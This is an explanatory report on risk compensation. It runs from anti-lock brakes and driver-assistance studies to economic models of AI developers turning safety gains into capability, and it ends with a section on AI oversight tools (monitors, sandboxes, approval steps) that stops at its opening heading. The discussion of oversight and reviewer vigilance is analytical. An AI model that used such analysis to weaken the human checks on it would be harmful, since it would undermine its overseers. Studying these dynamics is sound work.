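The brakes clearly prevented many minor crashes. Their overall effect on fatal crashes was between a 4 per cent fall and a 2 per cent rise. Kahane and Dang measured these changes against a control group of crashes that the brakes should not affect, including those in which the car was hit from behind. If Evans was right that cars with anti-lock brakes are hit from behind more often, the control group was too large for those cars, and the figures are somewhat too favourable to the brakes.

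For cars, the fall in non-fatal injury crashes was also about 6 per cent. The German prediction was 10 to 15 per cent, so 40 to 60 per cent of the expected benefit was missing. The offset share would be 0.4 to 0.6 if bolder driving explained the whole shortfall, but lower if the prediction was too high or drivers used the brakes badly.

### Bolder driving or badly used brakes?

Winston, Maheshri and Mannering blamed bolder driving for the disappointing record, but there are at least three other explanations. Drivers may have taken their foot off the pedal when it shook, or pumped it as they would with ordinary brakes, and so lost braking power. They may have swerved too sharply in a panic and left the road, because anti-lock brakes let the car follow the steering when locked wheels would have made it slide straight on. Or the cars may have changed in other ways, for example by gaining more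 powerful engines in the same year as the new brakes.

The last explanation is the weakest, because a 1994 Swedish study found the same shift from hitting other vehicles to running off the road, even though Swedes drove a very different mix of cars.

Misuse should become less common as people gain experience with their brakes, while bolder driving should persist or grow. From 1995, NHTSA, manufacturers and insurers ran campaigns that told drivers to "stomp, stay, and steer". In 2001, Farmer studied the same model years again, using crashes from 1996 to 1998, and no longer found a significant increase in cars running off the road. Kahane and Dang's long-run increase of 9 per cent is also far below the original 28 per cent. Misuse therefore explains the early increase better than bolder driving does.

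Harless and Hoffer (2002) found that the early problem was almost entirely confined to drinking drivers. From 1993 to 1995, drinking drivers had 64 per cent more fatal crashes than expected in cars with anti-lock brakes, while sober drivers had 11 per cent fewer. By 1996 to 1998 the increase among drinking drivers had disappeared. Harless and Hoffer thought these drivers had at first been especially bad at using the brakes but had gradually learned about them. Drunk people also take more risks, so the figures for 1993 to 1995 could reflect either poor use of the brakes or bolder driving. Bolder driving is a weaker explanation for the later improvement, because there is no obvious reason why drinking drivers would have become more cautious.

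The British survey also suggests that some drivers misused anti-lock brakes. Among drivers who had them, those who knew more about them reported fewer accidents. If people drove more boldly because they understood how well the brakes worked, the best-informed drivers' safety should have suffered most. But well-informed drivers also know the brakes' limits, such as that they don't stop a car much sooner on a dry road, so badly informed drivers may have been both clumsier and more overconfident. Careful people may also learn more about their cars. Older men who knew a lot about the brakes still reported more accidents with them, so ignorance was not the whole problem.

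Misuse does not easily explain the increase that remained after years of experience. The increase was concentrated on wet, snowy and icy roads, where anti-lock brakes are most likely to activate. On dry roads it was only 4 per cent and could be due to chance. This pattern is consistent with drivers steering off the road, but also with drivers taking slippery bends too fast. Anti-lock brakes do not help a driver who skids in a bend without braking.

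American pickup trucks provide a rough test of the two possibilities. Many had anti-lock brakes only on the rear wheels, which kept the truck straight but let the front wheels lock, so the driver could not steer during a hard stop. If anti-lock brakes made owners drive more boldly, these trucks should also have run off the road more often. NHTSA's 1993 study found that non-fatal rollovers fell by about 30 per cent and side impacts with fixed objects by about 20 per cent, although fatal crashes off the road did not fall. These results favour the steering explanation, but unloaded trucks are especially likely to spin when their rear wheels lock, so the brakes may have prevented enough crashes to hide some bolder driving.

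Experiments did not confirm the steering explanation. Drivers in test-track and simulator studies sometimes steered too sharply when avoiding a sudden obstacle, but they rarely left the road as a result. NHTSA's researchers also found little evidence that drivers with anti-lock brakes drove more aggressively. Kahane and Dang wrote in 2009 that they still had no convincing explanation for the additional crashes.

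Bolder driving probably offset some of the safety benefit among drivers who knew their brakes well and gained by saving time, such as the Munich taxi drivers. There is only weak evidence that it caused most of the shortfall for other drivers.

### Stability control and motorcycles

Electronic stability control uses the hardware of anti-lock brakes and adds sensors that compare where the driver is steering with how the car is moving. If the car starts to slide off course, the system brakes individual wheels or reduces engine power. Anti-lock brakes do nothing until the driver presses the pedal, but stability control can act before the driver has noticed any danger.

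Stability control has much larger measured benefits than anti-lock brakes alone. In 2007 NHTSA compared vehicles that all had anti-lock brakes, some with stability control and some without. Fatal crashes in which the vehicle ran off the road were 36 per cent lower for cars with stability control and 70 per cent lower for light trucks with it. Fatal crashes of all kinds were 14 per cent lower for cars and 28 per cent lower for light trucks. The agency's 2011 update, which used more data, put the overall reductions at 23 per cent for cars and 20 per cent for light trucks. From September 2011 the United States required stability control on all new passenger vehicles, which in practice meant they had to have anti-lock brakes too.

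Drivers have less opportunity to exploit stability control than anti-lock brakes. Someone who expects to stop sooner can follow more closely on every trip, whether or not the anti-lock system ever activates. To exploit stability control, a driver would have to corner near the point of skidding, where the system may slow the car down. Stability control also needs no skill from the driver, so its better crash record is equally consistent with misuse having reduced the benefit of anti-lock brakes. The crash figures alone cannot show which difference mattered more.

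Motorcyclists have much more reason than car drivers to notice anti-lock brakes. A rider who locks the front wheel usually falls, and many riders brake too gently in an emergency because they fear falling. In 2022 America's Insurance Institute for Highway Safety estimated that motorcycles with optional anti-lock brakes had a 22 per cent lower rate of fatal crashes than the same models without them. Its first estimate, in 2011, was 37 per cent. Riders who pay extra for the brakes may be more careful than others, so even the lower figure may be too high.

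If the estimate is roughly right, people who notice a safety device do not always waste its benefit. A rider who trusts the brakes may go faster, but may also brake harder when a car pulls out, which makes the brakes more effective.

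## Automatic emergency braking and partial driving automation

Automatic emergency braking uses radar or a camera to detect an imminent collision, warns the driver, and brakes by itself if necessary, whereas anti-lock brakes work only when the driver presses the pedal. Partial driving automation uses similar sensors continuously to keep the car in the middle of its lane and a set distance from the vehicle in front, but the driver has to supervise it and take over whenever it cannot handle a situation. According to the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS, 2024), which American insurers fund, more than half of the new models on sale in the United States in 2023 offered partial automation.

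Emergency braking barely meets the first two of Hedlund's four conditions for offsetting behaviour, that drivers notice the device and that it affects them. It acts so rarely that the car feels no different on most trips, and, as with stability control, drivers could exploit it fully only by coming close to a crash. They could still glance at a phone more often because they believe the car will stop. Partial automation meets all four conditions. Drivers turn it on, feel it steering all the time, and get a chance to eat or read a message. How freely they can do so depends mostly on how the car checks their attention.

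### Emergency braking in the crash records

The largest studies come from the Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety (PARTS), which brings together carmakers and NHTSA. Nine carmakers supplied records of 98 million vehicles, covering 168 models from model years 2015 to 2023. The non-profit MITRE Corporation matched these to police reports of 21.2 million crashes in 16 states. The table gives the results from PARTS's *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025).

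| System | Type of crash | All crashes | Fatal or serious crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency braking | Hitting the vehicle ahead | Down 49% | Down 42% |
| Emergency braking for pedestrians | Hitting a pedestrian or cyclist | Down 8.5% (injury crashes only) | Down 10% |
| Lane departure warning | Running off the road | No clear effect | No clear effect |
| Warning and lane keeping | Running off the road | Down 5% | No clear effect |
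| Warning, lane keeping and lane centring | Running off the road | Down 4% | Down 12% |

Automatic emergency braking has improved. PARTS's *A Study on Real-world Effectiveness of Model Year 2015–2023 Advanced Driver Assistance* (2025) found that it reduced front-to-rear crashes by 46 per cent in cars from model years 2015 to 2017 and by 52 per cent in those from 2021 to 2023.

PARTS did not know how far each car had travelled, so it used cars hit from behind to estimate how common emergency braking was on the road, since being hit from behind depends mainly on the other driver. In the data from PARTS's *Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2026), 38.2 per cent of the cars hit from behind on dry roads had emergency braking, compared with 20.6 per cent of the cars that hit the one ahead. Dividing the odds in the second group (20.6 to 79.4) by the odds in the first (38.2 to 61.8) gives 0.42,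 a reduction of 58 per cent. The published figure of 49 per cent is lower because PARTS adjusted for differences between drivers and roads, and for the fact that newer cars crash less anyway.

On icy roads the same rough calculation gives a reduction of only 22 per cent. PARTS had no data on how people drove, so it could not rule out bolder driving, but poor grip is enough to explain a gap like this.

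The 49 per cent already includes any reaction by drivers. If people with emergency braking followed more closely or looked away more, and so hit more cars, those crashes are in the count. If the brakes would have prevented every such crash had nobody changed their driving, the offset share would be 1 − 49/100, or 0.51. If they would have prevented 60 per cent, it would be 0.18. Nobody has measured in traffic what share the brakes would prevent if driving stayed the same, so only the upper limit of 0.51 is known. That limit applies only to this type of crash, and a distracted driver can also run off the road or hit a cyclist.

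The measure of exposure is a weak point. Cars with anti-lock brakes seemed to be hit from behind more often, and cars that brake suddenly by themselves may be too. If emergency braking made cars 10 per cent more likely to be hit from behind, the true reduction would be 44 per cent instead of 49 (0.51 × 1.10 = 0.56).

Studies that measure exposure in other ways give similar results. Cicchino (2024), in *Convenience or safety system*, estimated mileage from odometer readings and found that Nissan Rogues with emergency braking hit the vehicle ahead 49 per cent less often per mile on motorways than Rogues without it. F&I and Showroom's *Automatic brakes cut crashes, studies say* reports a 43 per cent reduction for pickup trucks, measured per year on the road. A yearly rate would include crashes from any extra driving, so extra driving does not seem to have cancelled the gain.

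Insurance claims are less specific, because they cover many kinds of crash. IIHS's *Safety benefits stack up from driver assistance features* (2026) describes a study of Mazdas from 2015 to 2023. Those with emergency braking alone had 13 per cent fewer claims for damage to other people's property and 9 per cent fewer for injuries to other people. Those with the fullest set of features had 39 per cent fewer property claims, partly because automatic braking in reverse prevents many car park collisions. The newer cars also had better versions of the older features. There is no sign in these figures that drivers protected themselves at other people's expense.

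Age differences also provide little support for offsetting behaviour. PARTS found that emergency braking prevented 52 per cent of these crashes for drivers under 25 and 35 per cent for those aged 75 or more. If young drivers were taking more risks because they had the brakes, one would expect a smaller reduction for them than for older drivers. However, young drivers may also have more of the careless crashes that the brakes can prevent.

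### Partial automation in crashes and claims

A bulletin from the Highway Loss Data Institute (HLDI), which works with IIHS and analyses insurance claims, reported early evidence that Nissan's partial automation system, ProPILOT Assist, was preventing crashes. When HLDI studied Nissan Rogues again in 2021, property damage claims were 8 per cent lower with emergency braking, but ProPILOT Assist brought no further reduction. BMW's partial automation system did not reduce claims further either.

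Cicchino's study of police reports found an apparent benefit from ProPILOT Assist, but the system probably did not cause it. Compared with Rogues that had no crash avoidance features, those with ProPILOT Assist hit the vehicle ahead 62 per cent less often, a bigger reduction than the 49 per cent for emergency braking alone. They also had 44 per cent fewer crashes from drifting out of their lane. However, the apparent benefit was just as large on roads with speed limits of 35 mph or less, where drivers rarely use the system and its steering works only behind another vehicle. Rogues with the system were also more likely to have good headlights, and the difference in crash rates was greatest in the dark.

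For BMWs, she found no significant effect on lane departures. She also cites a 2022 study of General Motors' Super Cruise by Leslie and colleagues, which found no meaningful difference in crash risk on motorways. In the PARTS results, adding lane centring to lane keeping did not clearly change the total number of cars running off the road.

Partial automation includes adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car ahead, and studies have linked this to less tailgating and fewer lane changes. Drivers may have offset this benefit by paying less attention. But Winston, Maheshri and Mannering drew the same kind of conclusion about airbags without observing how anyone drove, and in both cases there are other possible explanations. Here, emergency braking may already prevent most of the crashes that partial automation could, leaving little to gain.

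The effect may also be too small to see in insurance claims. In 2021 interstate highways carried 26 per cent of American traffic but had 10 per cent of the crashes. If drivers used partial automation for half of their interstate miles and it prevented 30 per cent of the crashes on those miles, total crashes would fall by 1.5 per cent (0.10 × 0.5 × 0.3).

In the 2026 PARTS study, cars with lane centring made up an unexpectedly large share of those that ran off roads with three lanes, or with five or more. PARTS found this puzzling, since roads with many lanes are often the major highways for which carmakers design these systems. Drivers who relied on the systems there might well look away more, which could explain the result. But four-lane roads did not show the same pattern, and PARTS did not know whether any of the systems were on when the cars left the road.

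Carmakers' own figures can make partial automation look much safer than it is. In the interstate figures above, interstates had just under a third as many crashes per mile driven as other roads. A useless system that people used only on interstates would therefore appear to cut crashes by about two-thirds compared with driving on other roads. Cicchino cites a 2024 study by Goodall, who adjusted Tesla's published crash rates for the amount of motorway driving and found a smaller gap between the rates with and without its Autopilot system than Tesla had reported.

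### What drivers did over a month

Field studies show more directly what drivers do with partial automation. IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) describes two studies that IIHS ran with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. In the first, 29 volunteers drove a Volvo with the Pilot Assist system for four weeks. The volunteers formed three groups because Volvo updated the software during the study. All three groups ate, groomed themselves or used electronic devices more often with Pilot Assist on than when driving unaided.

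The first two groups were more distracted while using the system in the second fortnight than in the first. In the third group, which had improved steering and attention reminders, the level of distraction did not change over the month, but drivers were distracted more than 30 per cent of the time they used the system. IIHS could not tell whether the software explained the difference, because it had recruited people who drove a lot on motorways for the third group, and each group had only nine or ten drivers.

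The comparison may overstate how much distraction the system caused. A driver who wants to eat a sandwich may turn on Pilot Assist first, which would shift the distraction to assisted driving without adding to the total. Doing so could even be safer if the car handles those minutes better than a driver with one hand on the wheel.

IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* describes an earlier study in which people used adaptive cruise control, which leaves the steering to them. As drivers of one model got used to it, they looked at or picked up their phones more but did not text more. Drivers using adaptive cruise control were no more likely than unaided drivers to take both hands off the wheel, but drivers using Pilot Assist were. People seem to have relaxed mainly in the part of the task the car had taken over.

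The second of the 2024 studies followed 14 people who were new to partial automation as they drove a 2020 Tesla Model 3 for a month. Autopilot then checked the driver's attention only by measuring the turning force on the steering wheel. If it detected none, it displayed a reminder. If the driver did not respond, the warnings became louder and more urgent. Eventually the car slowed to a stop, and Autopilot could not be used for the rest of the trip.

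The volunteers drove about 12,000 miles with Autopilot on and received 3,858 warnings, about one every three miles. Roughly half came when they had at least one hand on the wheel but were not turning it enough for the sensor to detect, so the number of warnings is a poor measure of inattention. Between the first week and the fourth, initial reminders per mile rose by 26 per cent, while the rate at which they escalated fell by 64 per cent, as drivers learned how soon they needed to nudge the wheel. Around the time of each reminder, they also looked away, did other things and took both hands off the wheel more often, and they let go again sooner once the reminder stopped.

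### Chosen inattention and failing vigilance

A driver may stop watching the road for two reasons. Someone who reads a message because the car is steering has chosen to pay less attention, which is offsetting behaviour. Someone else may try to watch but be unable to stay alert when nothing goes wrong, which is a failure of vigilance. If a system requires intervention once in 5,000 miles, a driver travelling at 60 mph has to watch it for about 83 hours between faults. People who review the actions of AI agents can lose vigilance in the same way.

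Drivers who read messages or stare blankly at the road can cancel an engineering improvement. Suppose a better system has 2 dangerous faults per 10,000 miles instead of 10, but the chance that the driver misses each one rises from 1 per cent to 8 per cent. The expected number of missed faults per 10,000 miles rises from 0.10 to 0.16. The crash figures would be the same for either kind of inattention. Police reports rarely help to tell them apart, since IIHS found in August 2026 that officers usually fail to record phone use.

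The Tesla study is the best evidence that much of the inattention was deliberate. Its drivers responded to reminders faster while looking away more. If they had simply become less alert, they should have responded more slowly and let more reminders escalate. The drivers who checked their phones more but did not text more also seem to have chosen which risks to take.

The growth of inattention over the weeks also fits rising trust better than mental fatigue, because fatigue should build up during a drive and ease after a break, whereas trust carries over to the next trip. However, the studies did not compare the beginnings and ends of long drives. They also recorded what drivers did with their eyes and hands, and a driver whose mind has wandered may still be facing the road with both hands on the wheel. Failing vigilance could therefore be common without appearing in these results. To detect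 it, researchers would need to measure how quickly drivers who appear attentive react to a fault. The two problems can also combine, as when a driver picks up a phone because watching the road has become dull.

If drivers are choosing to look away, carmakers can make that harder or penalize it. Autopilot's escalating warnings changed drivers' behavior, but drivers could satisfy the sensor by nudging the wheel. An eye-tracking camera would be harder to satisfy without looking at the road. Locking drivers out of the system is a stronger penalty, but it does not deter everyone. Of the 16 lockouts in the Tesla study, 12 involved the same person. Motor1's *IIHS*, a news article about the two studies, adds that IIHS had given nearly all of 14 carmakers poor ratings for driver monitoring.

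Penalties help much less when a driver is already trying to concentrate. An alert may rouse a drowsy driver, but Mazda's Driver Attention Alert, designed to detect fatigue and distraction, brought no further reduction in claims. This is weak evidence against such alerts, because Mazda's works only after about 20 minutes of driving at 41 to 86 mph and so may seldom have come on.

Another approach is to give drivers more to do, for example by letting them make small steering corrections without switching the automation off. IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* reports that owners of cars that allow this were 40 to 48 per cent less likely than others to say they would keep their hands off the wheel in situations that make most drivers nervous. The finding is based only on what owners said they would do, and it concerns their choices more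 than their alertness.

Designers can also build systems that don't depend on the driver's attention. Emergency braking works without it for a few seconds at a time, and driverless cars work without it for the whole journey. In July 2026 IIHS reported that Waymo's driverless cars had crash rates 68 per cent lower than those of human drivers, but it called for a better way to track their safety as they spread.

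## Models of how AI developers respond to better safety methods

Most research on how AI developers react to better safety methods uses mathematical models, because nobody has recorded their reactions the way researchers can film drivers using automated steering. In 2024 the economist Philip Trammell published one of the simplest models, which has a single developer and no competitors. He gave the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains an AI system on people's ratings of its answers. Because this method makes a system more reliable, it may also make a company comfortable releasing a more capable and more dangerous one.

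### One developer's choice

In Trammell's model, the developer chooses a level of capability, C, which covers both how powerful the system is and how widely people use it. Others have already done an amount of safety work, S. The system either causes a catastrophe or turns out to be safe, and the probability of survival is

survival = exp(−C/S)

where exp(x) is the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. If all goes well, the developer's payoff is C + k, where k is the value of life without the system. A catastrophe counts as 0. The developer therefore picks the C that maximizes exp(−C/S) × (C + k).

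Adding capability raises the payoff at a proportional rate of 1/(C + k) and lowers the chance of survival at a proportional rate of 1/S. The developer stops where these rates are equal, at C = S − k. If S is smaller than k, the best choice is to release nothing.

Suppose k is 1. When S is 1, the developer releases nothing and survival is certain. When S is 2, the developer chooses a capability of 1, and the probability of survival falls to exp(−1/2), or 0.61. When S is 4, the developer chooses a capability of 3, and the probability falls to exp(−3/4), or 0.47. If the developer had kept capability at 1, raising S from 2 to 4 would have cut the risk of catastrophe from 39 to 22 per cent. Instead the risk rose to 53 per cent, so the offset share is about 1.8.

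Doubling safety work, S, halves the proportion of survival lost with each added unit of capability, C, so the developer adds capability until C + k has doubled. Because k stays fixed, C must more than double, and here it triples. Capability has then grown by a larger factor than safety work, so survival falls.

The developer is better off by its own standards, since its expected payoff rises from 0.61 × 2 = 1.2 to 0.47 × 4 = 1.9. People with more to lose may be worse off. For someone who benefits from the system as much as the developer does but values life without it at 10, the expected payoff falls from 0.61 × 11 = 6.7 to 0.47 × 13 = 6.1.

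The result depends heavily on k. If the developer considers life without the system as bad as a catastrophe, k is 0 and the probability of survival is 0.37 however much safety work anyone does. Wilde's risk homeostasis also predicts a complete offset, but there it comes from a target level of risk, while here it comes from weighing gains against dangers. If the developer considers life without the system even worse than a catastrophe, k is negative and safety work raises the probability of survival. Trammell thought a positive k was most plausible.

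### When capability reaches a limit

The model so far assumes that the developer always gains from more capability. In practice there is usually a performance limit, a level of use beyond which a user gains nothing more, even if safety were no concern. Trammell's example was flying. An airline that ignored safety altogether could offer slightly cheaper tickets and save passengers a few minutes, but not much else. He thought this helped explain why racing drivers, for whom a little more speed can decide a race, seem to react more to safety devices than pilots do.

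The table shows what happens when k is 1 and the developer gains nothing from a capability above 3.

| Safety work (S) | Capability, no limit | Survival, no limit | Capability, limit of 3 | Survival, limit of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.61 | 1 | 0.61 |
| 4 | 3 | 0.47 | 3 | 0.47 |
| 6 | 5 | 0.43 | 3 | 0.61 |
| 10 | 9 | 0.41 | 3 | 0.74 |
| 30 | 29 | 0.38 | 3 | 0.90 |

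With the limit, survival follows a U shape as safety work increases. It falls while the developer uses safety gains to add capability, reaches its lowest point at the limit, and then rises because the developer can no longer use the gains that way. Safety work has to grow from 2 to 6 before survival returns to 0.61. Trammell saw a similar pattern in aviation. If aeroplanes still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' prototypes, hardly anyone would fly and few people would die in crashes. Early improvements made flying common enough to kill many people, and later ones greatly reduced the risk of each flight.

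He considered the sharp turn at the limit unrealistic. The last steps towards the limit probably benefit the developer very little, so even a cautious developer's reaction should fade gradually instead of stopping at one point.

The U shape also depends on the formula for survival, which Trammell chose because it was easy to work with. His results carry over only partly to another simple formula, S/(C + S), though he expected them to carry over fully. With k at 1, a developer under that formula releases nothing until S passes 1, then wants as much capability as possible and goes straight to the limit of 3. Survival drops from 1 to about 0.25, then climbs to 0.40 when S is 2 and 0.57 when S is 4. When S is between 2 and 4, more safety work lowers survival under the first formula but raises it under the second. Both formulas are guesses, and nobody has the data to choose between them.

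The effect of safety research also depends on which systems it makes safer. Suppose a developer can release a modest system worth 1, with a 0.80 chance of survival, or an advanced one worth 3, with a 0.35 chance, and k is again 1. The developer releases the modest system because it has the higher expected payoff (0.80 × (1 + 1) = 1.6, against 0.35 × (3 + 1) = 1.4). If research makes only the modest system safer, raising its chance of survival to 0.90, the developer still releases it and is more likely to survive. But if research instead raises only the advanced system's chance to 0.45, that system's expected payoff rises to 1.8, so the developer switches to it and the chance of survival falls from 0.80 to 0.45. Trammell therefore saw an advantage in safety work on systems that companies were going to release anyway, though he noted that there are other good reasons to work on the most advanced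 ones.

### Rivals who spend safety on performance

Competition gives developers another reason to respond to a safety gain by taking more risk. *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App* (2022), by Robert Trager, Paolo Bova, Nicholas Emery-Xu, Eoghan Stafford and Allan Dafoe, examines whether breakthroughs in AI safety will always lead to safer systems. Their model starts from a curve showing the best performance a company can reach at each level of safety. A company that accepts more risk can build a more capable system and is more likely to beat its rivals, provided there is no disaster.

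A safety breakthrough shifts the whole curve, so every company's system would be safer at the same performance as before. But each company can now also raise performance without taking more risk than before, and if it doesn't, a rival may. Modeling Cooperation, a group that worked with Trager to turn the model into an interactive tool, explains that this competition can cancel the entire safety benefit.

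A much cruder model of a race than theirs shows how. Two developers compete for a fixed prize, and each one's chance of winning is its share of their combined capability. The chance of survival is exp(−combined capability/S), where a higher S means better safety methods. Each developer's best choice is then a capability of S/2, so their combined capability rises in step with S and the chance of survival stays at 0.37. If neither can usefully go beyond a capability of 3, they reach that limit when S is 6. Further safety improvements then raise the chance of survival, which reaches 0.61 when S is 12. The two would do far better by agreeing to keep their capability close to zero, because each would still have an even chance of the prize, with almost no risk.

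In Trager and colleagues' model, too, a small advance may add no safety because companies convert it into performance, while an advance large enough to take them to the performance limit makes the world safer. Companies that care little about safety may already be at the limit, so they cannot convert an improvement into more performance. Safety research could therefore do the most good when developers are reckless, and small advances could do the least when developers are fairly careful. The model leaves out one exception, an advance that also helps researchers raise the limit. Modeling Cooperation expects companies at the limit to offset some of the safety gain in that case, but less than companies far below it would.

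An advance can raise total risk in the model only if it works at every level of performance and a particular mathematical formula determines who wins the race. Both assumptions are restrictive, and Modeling Cooperation calls the result "highly unlikely to apply in practice". Trammell, by contrast, thought that an offset share above 1 should be typical wherever life without the system is better than catastrophe and developers are holding back far below the performance limit. But he too relied on safety work that helps at high levels of capability as well as low ones. He expected offsetting behaviour usually to be only partial, because one of his conditions often fails and because developers take time to react, which leaves the safety gain intact in the meantime.

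### An experiment with a simulated race

People do not always behave as such models assume. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited participants online and paired them, with each person playing a company developing a technology. In every round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe development. Safe moved a player forward one step and Unsafe one and a half. Unsafe also earned more points immediately. Each player received 2 points if both chose Unsafe and 1 point if both chose Safe. If their choices differed, the Unsafe player received 2.4 points and the Safe player 0.6. The game lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20 per cent chance of being the last.

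The player who was ahead at the end won 100 points, or the two players split the points if they tied. But a winner or a tied player could suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback was the fraction of rounds in which that player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group.

Over an average game of nine rounds, two players who always chose Safe would each earn 59 points, while two who always chose Unsafe could expect about 7 if the maximum risk was 90 per cent. But a player who chose Unsafe once against a rival who never did would win the whole prize with only a 10 per cent chance of a setback. Players therefore had a strong incentive to get slightly ahead, even when an all-out race would leave both with far fewer points.

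Fernández Domingos and Han predicted before the experiment that players would choose Unsafe less often at a maximum risk of 90 per cent than at 60 per cent. They found no difference. Players' attitudes to risk, measured in an earlier task, did not predict their choices either.

That failed prediction is the most interesting result for offsetting behaviour. Lowering the maximum from 90 to 60 per cent resembles a safety advance that makes each unsafe choice a third less dangerous. Players with the lower maximum did not make more unsafe choices, so they kept the whole benefit and the offset share was about 0. However, the study was too small to rule out a slight reaction, and it compared separate groups instead of showing the same players a safer technology.

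The group with a maximum of 10 per cent, which the researchers added later, did behave differently, but Fernández Domingos and Han give conflicting accounts of how. According to a chart caption, these players chose Unsafe less often than the others, while the regression estimates suggest they chose it more often. Even if they did choose it more often, this could hardly have cancelled the benefit. A player who chose Unsafe in every round of the 10 per cent game ran the same risk as one who chose it in a sixth of the rounds of the 60 per cent game, and players in all three groups chose it frequently.

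The researchers then looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 players. The clearest was that players copied their rivals. If a player had chosen Safe in the previous round, an Unsafe choice by the rival nearly doubled the odds that the player would choose Unsafe next.

The evidence for the effect in the study's title is weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step a player was behind was associated with about 34 per cent higher odds of choosing Unsafe. This was barely significant (p = 0.048), and not significant when the researchers left the player's first choice out of the statistical model. After rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, the estimates were in the opposite direction, with players who were ahead more likely to choose it again. The researchers found these patterns after their predictions had failed, so another experiment would need to confirm them.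 Players also risked only their own winnings, whereas an AI developer's mistake could harm its rivals and the public as well.

### Newer models of the race

Some economists have tried to quantify how AI developers respond to better safety methods. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three AI companies racing from a system that automates software engineering for AI to one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company divides its computing power among capabilities research, safety research, and serving customers. Reaching the second system sooner improves a company's chance of a commercial prize but leaves less time to accumulate the safety knowledge that makes later systems less dangerous.

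In Gan's model, the companies initially devote half their computing power to capability research, and the chance of catastrophe is 75 per cent. Gan then made safety research more productive.

| Productivity of safety research | Risk if companies kept their old speed | Share of computing power they now put into capability | Actual risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 75% | 50% | 75% |
| 1.25 times | 63% | 61% | 66% |
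| 1.5 times | 51% | 78% | 59% |
| 2 times | 32% | 95% | 44% |

In the second row, risk would have fallen by 12 percentage points if the companies had not raced faster, but it fell by only 9. Across the three improvements, racing faster cancelled 26 to 34 per cent of the reduction in risk, an offset share of about 0.3. In the last row, the companies could not spend any more on capability, because safety research took the remaining 5 per cent.

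Gan's offset share is much lower than Trammell's partly because the race in Gan's model ends at a fixed AI system. The companies can use a safety gain to reach that system sooner, but not to build a more dangerous one. The figures also depend on assumptions. The 75 per cent comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan set the strength of the competition so that the companies would choose the assumed speed. The model supports the claim that developers might waste part of a safety gain, but it does not measure how much.

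*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) presents a model in which better safety methods can instead encourage restraint. Two companies choose how fast to develop AI while a safety threshold rises at a steady rate. Danger arises only when the more advanced company exceeds the threshold, and it grows as the company moves further above it. The companies may race at full speed for ever, or pace themselves by letting capability rise only as fast as the threshold. Faster safety progress makes pacing easier to sustain and racing harder to sustain.

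In Fudenberg and Koh's model, companies that pace themselves still convert every safety advance into capability, but they stay safe because some level of capability is perfectly safe. In Trammell's formula, by contrast, any capability above zero carries some risk. Even very fast safety progress does not rule out a race in Fudenberg and Koh's model, because each company may still race if it expects the other to. Pacing also becomes harder if companies can hide their progress for a while, because a company that breaks the pace can build a bigger lead before its rival responds.

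Other models examine what developers do when they have more resources, as they do when a better method reduces the money or computing power that safety requires. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies that divide limited resources between speed and safety. With more companies, more resources go to speed. Giving each company more resources always shortens the race, but whether it raises or lowers the risk depends on the number of competitors. Extra resources are more likely to improve safety when there are few competitors, according to UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the three researchers work. When there are many, companies may keep racing even if they expect a bad outcome, because they would suffer from a rival's catastrophe anyway.

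Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023) found in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* that the answer also depends on how much harder safety becomes as performance rises. In one of their cases, safety and performance each grow with the square root of the computing power a developer devotes to them. Cheaper computing power then lowers overall safety if each 1 per cent gain in performance makes a system more than 1 per cent less safe, and raises it if the loss is smaller.

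### How much restraint is there to lose?

The main objection to Trammell's argument came from a reader who doubted that developers were holding back much. Offsetting behaviour requires what the reader called "meaningful restraint", meaning that developers would go considerably further if they weren't worried about safety. If they are already going as fast as they can, better safety methods can't make them go faster. In the example with a limit of 3, a developer already at the limit stays there when S doubles from 4 to 8, and survival rises from 0.47 to 0.69. The reader thought it possible that developers would never show much restraint, in which case safety work would simply be good.

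Trammell largely agreed about the situation in 2024, and added a note that he did not know whether offsetting behaviour was a large problem for AI. But he expected restraint to grow, because a developer has little reason to hold back a system that is neither very useful nor very dangerous, and much more reason to hold back one with enormous potential benefits and a serious risk of disaster. The pauses in training and withheld models of 2026 suggest that he was at least partly right, so the objection is weaker now than when the reader made it. It still applies to any developer that would not slow down for safety.

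The reader also pointed out that where developers do hold back, much of the danger comes from the least worried one, because that developer will press ahead. Research that helps everyone reach a similar view of the risks can therefore be valuable even if safer methods would lead to bolder releases. The reader thought much technical safety research did this, not only tests for dangerous capabilities. Trammell replied that, if so, his argument was a reason for safety research to keep doing it.

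His formula shows why revealing a danger differs from reducing it. Suppose k is 1 and S is really 2, but the developer believes it is 4. The developer chooses a capability of 3, expecting a survival rate of 0.47, but the true rate is exp(−3/2), or 0.22. A test that exposes the mistake raises survival to 0.61 because the developer cuts capability to 1, though the system is no safer at a given capability. Correcting the opposite error lowers survival. If S is really 4 and the developer believes it is 2, the test leads the developer to raise capability from 1 to 3, and survival falls from 0.78 to 0.47.

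## AI oversight tools and the freedom given to AI systems

An oversight tool is anything people use to watch, limit or check an AI system, such as a monitor, a sandbox (an isolated computer environment), a classifier, an approval step or a review. To tell whether such a tool leads people to take more risk, a researcher would need to know how much harm the AI system does per task, how many tasks people give it and how dangerous those tasks are, both with and without the tool. No developer has published all of this. The most complete figures are for coding agents, AI systems that write software and run commands on a user's computer.

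### Permission prompts and automatic approval

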